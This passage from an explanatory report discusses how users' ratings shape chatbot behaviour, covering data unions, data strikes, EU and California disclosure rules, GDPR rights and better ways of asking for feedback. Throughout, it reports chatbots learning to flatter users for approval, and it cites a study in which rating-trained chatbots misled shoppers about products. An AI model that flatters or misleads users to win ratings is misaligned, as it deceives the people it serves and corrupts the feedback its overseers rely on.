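Most groups would struggle to know in advance whether they could succeed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, argue that a group needs to estimate this before it acts, because its members may take risks by altering their data. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, work out how the result depends on the groups' sizes and on how well their goals align. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) adds estimates that a group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing. But these studies concern models that sort things into categories, and chatbot users usually don't know how many ratings the company has or how much weight it gives them.

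Organisers also have to overcome free-riding, the temptation to let others do the work, which *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces to classic research on collective action. The paper also examines how differential privacy makes it harder for a group to influence a model. Companies can use this method to protect privacy by limiting how much any one person's data can change the model and adding random noise during training.

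Some groups don't need to influence training. *Test-Time Collective Action* cites DoorDash drivers who agreed to decline low-paying orders so that the company's software would raise its offers. It also proposes ways for small groups of users to improve a model's results by changing their inputs, without the company retraining it. Users who dislike flattery could share instructions that make a chatbot more candid, but this would help only the people who used them.

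### Data unions

A data union is an organisation that negotiates with companies over its members' data. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl proposed such intermediaries in 2018, and the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 set rules for them, including member-run cooperatives. Data unions could bargain over payment and privacy, and the economic case for them is partly that one person's data reveal something about others. They could also bargain over how a company uses feedback, for example by seeking a limit on the weight of thumbs-up ratings.

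A data strike, in which members withhold their ratings, is the obvious threat, but it can backfire. Suppose that, in the example with a million raters, a tenth of those who prefer candour go on strike. The company then has 510,000 votes for flattery and 441,000 for candour, so flattery's share rises from 51% to almost 54%. With the penalty on drift, β, set to 0.1, the chatbot would flatter 81% of the time instead of 60%. If equal proportions of both sides went on strike, the chatbot would hardly change.

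A union of chatbot users would have more leverage if it offered feedback that the company couldn't easily replace. Experienced programmers or patients with a rare illness, for example, could supply careful corrections under a contract that stated how the company had to use their feedback. Unlike a public-input exercise, the contract would bind the company. But it would represent only the union's members, who might prefer a higher payment to a chatbot that treats other people better. It would therefore matter who runs the union and whether non-members have a say. No large chatbot company has publicly agreed to such terms with its users.

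### Disclosure and data rights

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary has a section on user data, where the company must state whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, such as their prompts, and whether it used data from its other services, which it must describe in general terms. The summary covers all stages of training, so it should include feedback used in RLHF.

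The template doesn't require a company to report how many ratings it used, how much each signal counted, or what kind of answer the ratings rewarded. OpenAI could have filled it in the same way before and after it added the thumbs signal to GPT-4o, because it already trained on user data. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine companies that don't comply.

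California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022, and it counts fine-tuning as training. Developers must publish a general description of their datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of data points, when they collected the data, and whether it contains personal information. The law doesn't treat ratings as a separate category, and it specifies no penalty of its own.

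Both laws apply whether or not users organise, but they only require the company to describe its data. A more useful disclosure would include the weight of each feedback signal and the list of rewarded features that an audit can produce. Organised users could negotiate over these details, but the details would also help people who want to manipulate the chatbot, so the company might publish the features and show the exact weights only to an auditor.

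The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people more control over their own data. If a company relies on consent, users can withdraw it at any time, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful. If the company relies on its "legitimate interests", users can object, and the company must stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, and to give people an unconditional right to object.

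It is less clear how far these rights reach once training is over. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, a company has to show that the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant. If the company trained the model unlawfully, a regulator can order remedies up to deleting it.

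These rules matter most for the conversation attached to a rating, because a model may memorise parts of it. A single rating among a million changes the model so little that nobody could recover it, and the right to erasure probably doesn't cover its effect on the chatbot's behaviour. Even if it did, removing that effect would leave the behaviour practically unchanged.

Data rights protect privacy, but they are therefore a poor way to influence a chatbot's behaviour. They also depend on people using them, and most people never change their settings. If those who object differ from those who don't, the remaining feedback becomes less representative, as in the data strike.

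Lawmakers could go further and set the rules models follow. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) point out that in the United States, regulating the content of documents such as Claude's constitution conflicts with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A law that requires disclosure or a fair procedure may be easier to defend than one that prescribes a chatbot's values.

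### Changing the feedback question

A thumbs-up button collects very little information, and companies could learn more by asking a better question. They could, for example, tell people that their answer will train a model. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool tested this in 2024 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. Participants refused unfair offers more often if they knew that their choices would train an AI to make such offers, even if they would never benefit from that AI. Some were invited back and told that they were no longer training it, and they continued to refuse unfair offers more often.

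The experiment suggests that people consider others when they know their choices will shape a system. But it involved offers of money, which are easy to judge as fair or unfair. A notice about training wouldn't lead people to correct for flattery they don't recognise. It would also encourage people who want more influence to rate strategically.

A company could also ask users separately whether they liked an answer and whether the chatbot should answer people that way. A user could honestly say yes to the first question and no to the second. The company would then have to decide which response to train on, and it could no longer claim that approval clicks had settled the matter. Coyne suggests asking whether a system should be able to produce a particular output, which invites raters to make a decision instead of reporting a preference. Survey research shows that small changes in wording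 can alter people's answers considerably, but Coyne's proposal is philosophical and he didn't test it.

Asking for reasons is the option with the most evidence. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) drew on the roughly 1,000 participants in OpenAI's exercise on the Model Spec. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The team kept about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts and removed entries such as "+1" and "I like this".

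Participants' reasons revealed conflicts that a choice between two answers would hide. When the prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some wanted the chatbot to leave out religious comments, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

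They then tested whether the criteria predicted what people would prefer. In a new study, 982 people, 297 of whom had not helped write the criteria, ranked new answers to 140 prompts. The answer that fitted the criteria better won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The criteria matched the group's overall ranking about 75% of the time. They therefore reflect some of what people prefer, but miss a good deal. The study didn't test whether a chatbot trained on them would flatter less.

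What feedback reveals also depends on which answers people are given to compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that the answers models generate are often too similar to show how people's values differ. Asking a model for deliberately different answers made these differences much easier to learn. The paper's Community Alignment dataset, collected this way, contains 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries.

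Finally, a company could ask users for feedback again later, when they know how the advice turned out. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton University tested this in 2025 with a chatbot that advised shoppers. Training on immediate ratings made the chatbot more likely to mislead shoppers about products. The problem shrank when the training used ratings that simulated shoppers gave after learning the outcome. In a study with real people, the resulting chatbot was more helpful and users were more satisfied. This works when users find out that they were misled. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassured after a quarrel with a friend may never find out, because the friend may just stop calling.

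These questions take more effort than a click, so fewer users would answer them. But a company doesn't need everyone to answer. If it asked 10,000 randomly chosen users and all of them replied, it could measure opinion to within about one percentage point. Organised groups would have less influence, because they couldn't decide who was asked. The company would still have to check whether people who ignored the questions differed from those who answered.

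A representative sample may also miss problems that only a small group can see. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that feedback from people in different social positions can expose mistakes that a more uniform group overlooks. They also warn that raters can deliberately approve unethical answers. A company could therefore recruit extra people from groups that its chatbot might harm, and compare their answers with those of the random sample before training on either.

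Asking the public for input does not oblige a company to act on it. The company could commit to acting by announcing, before it asks, which results would block a release or change a rule, and by letting an outside auditor check that it followed through. OpenAI and Anthropic made no such commitment in their public-input exercises.
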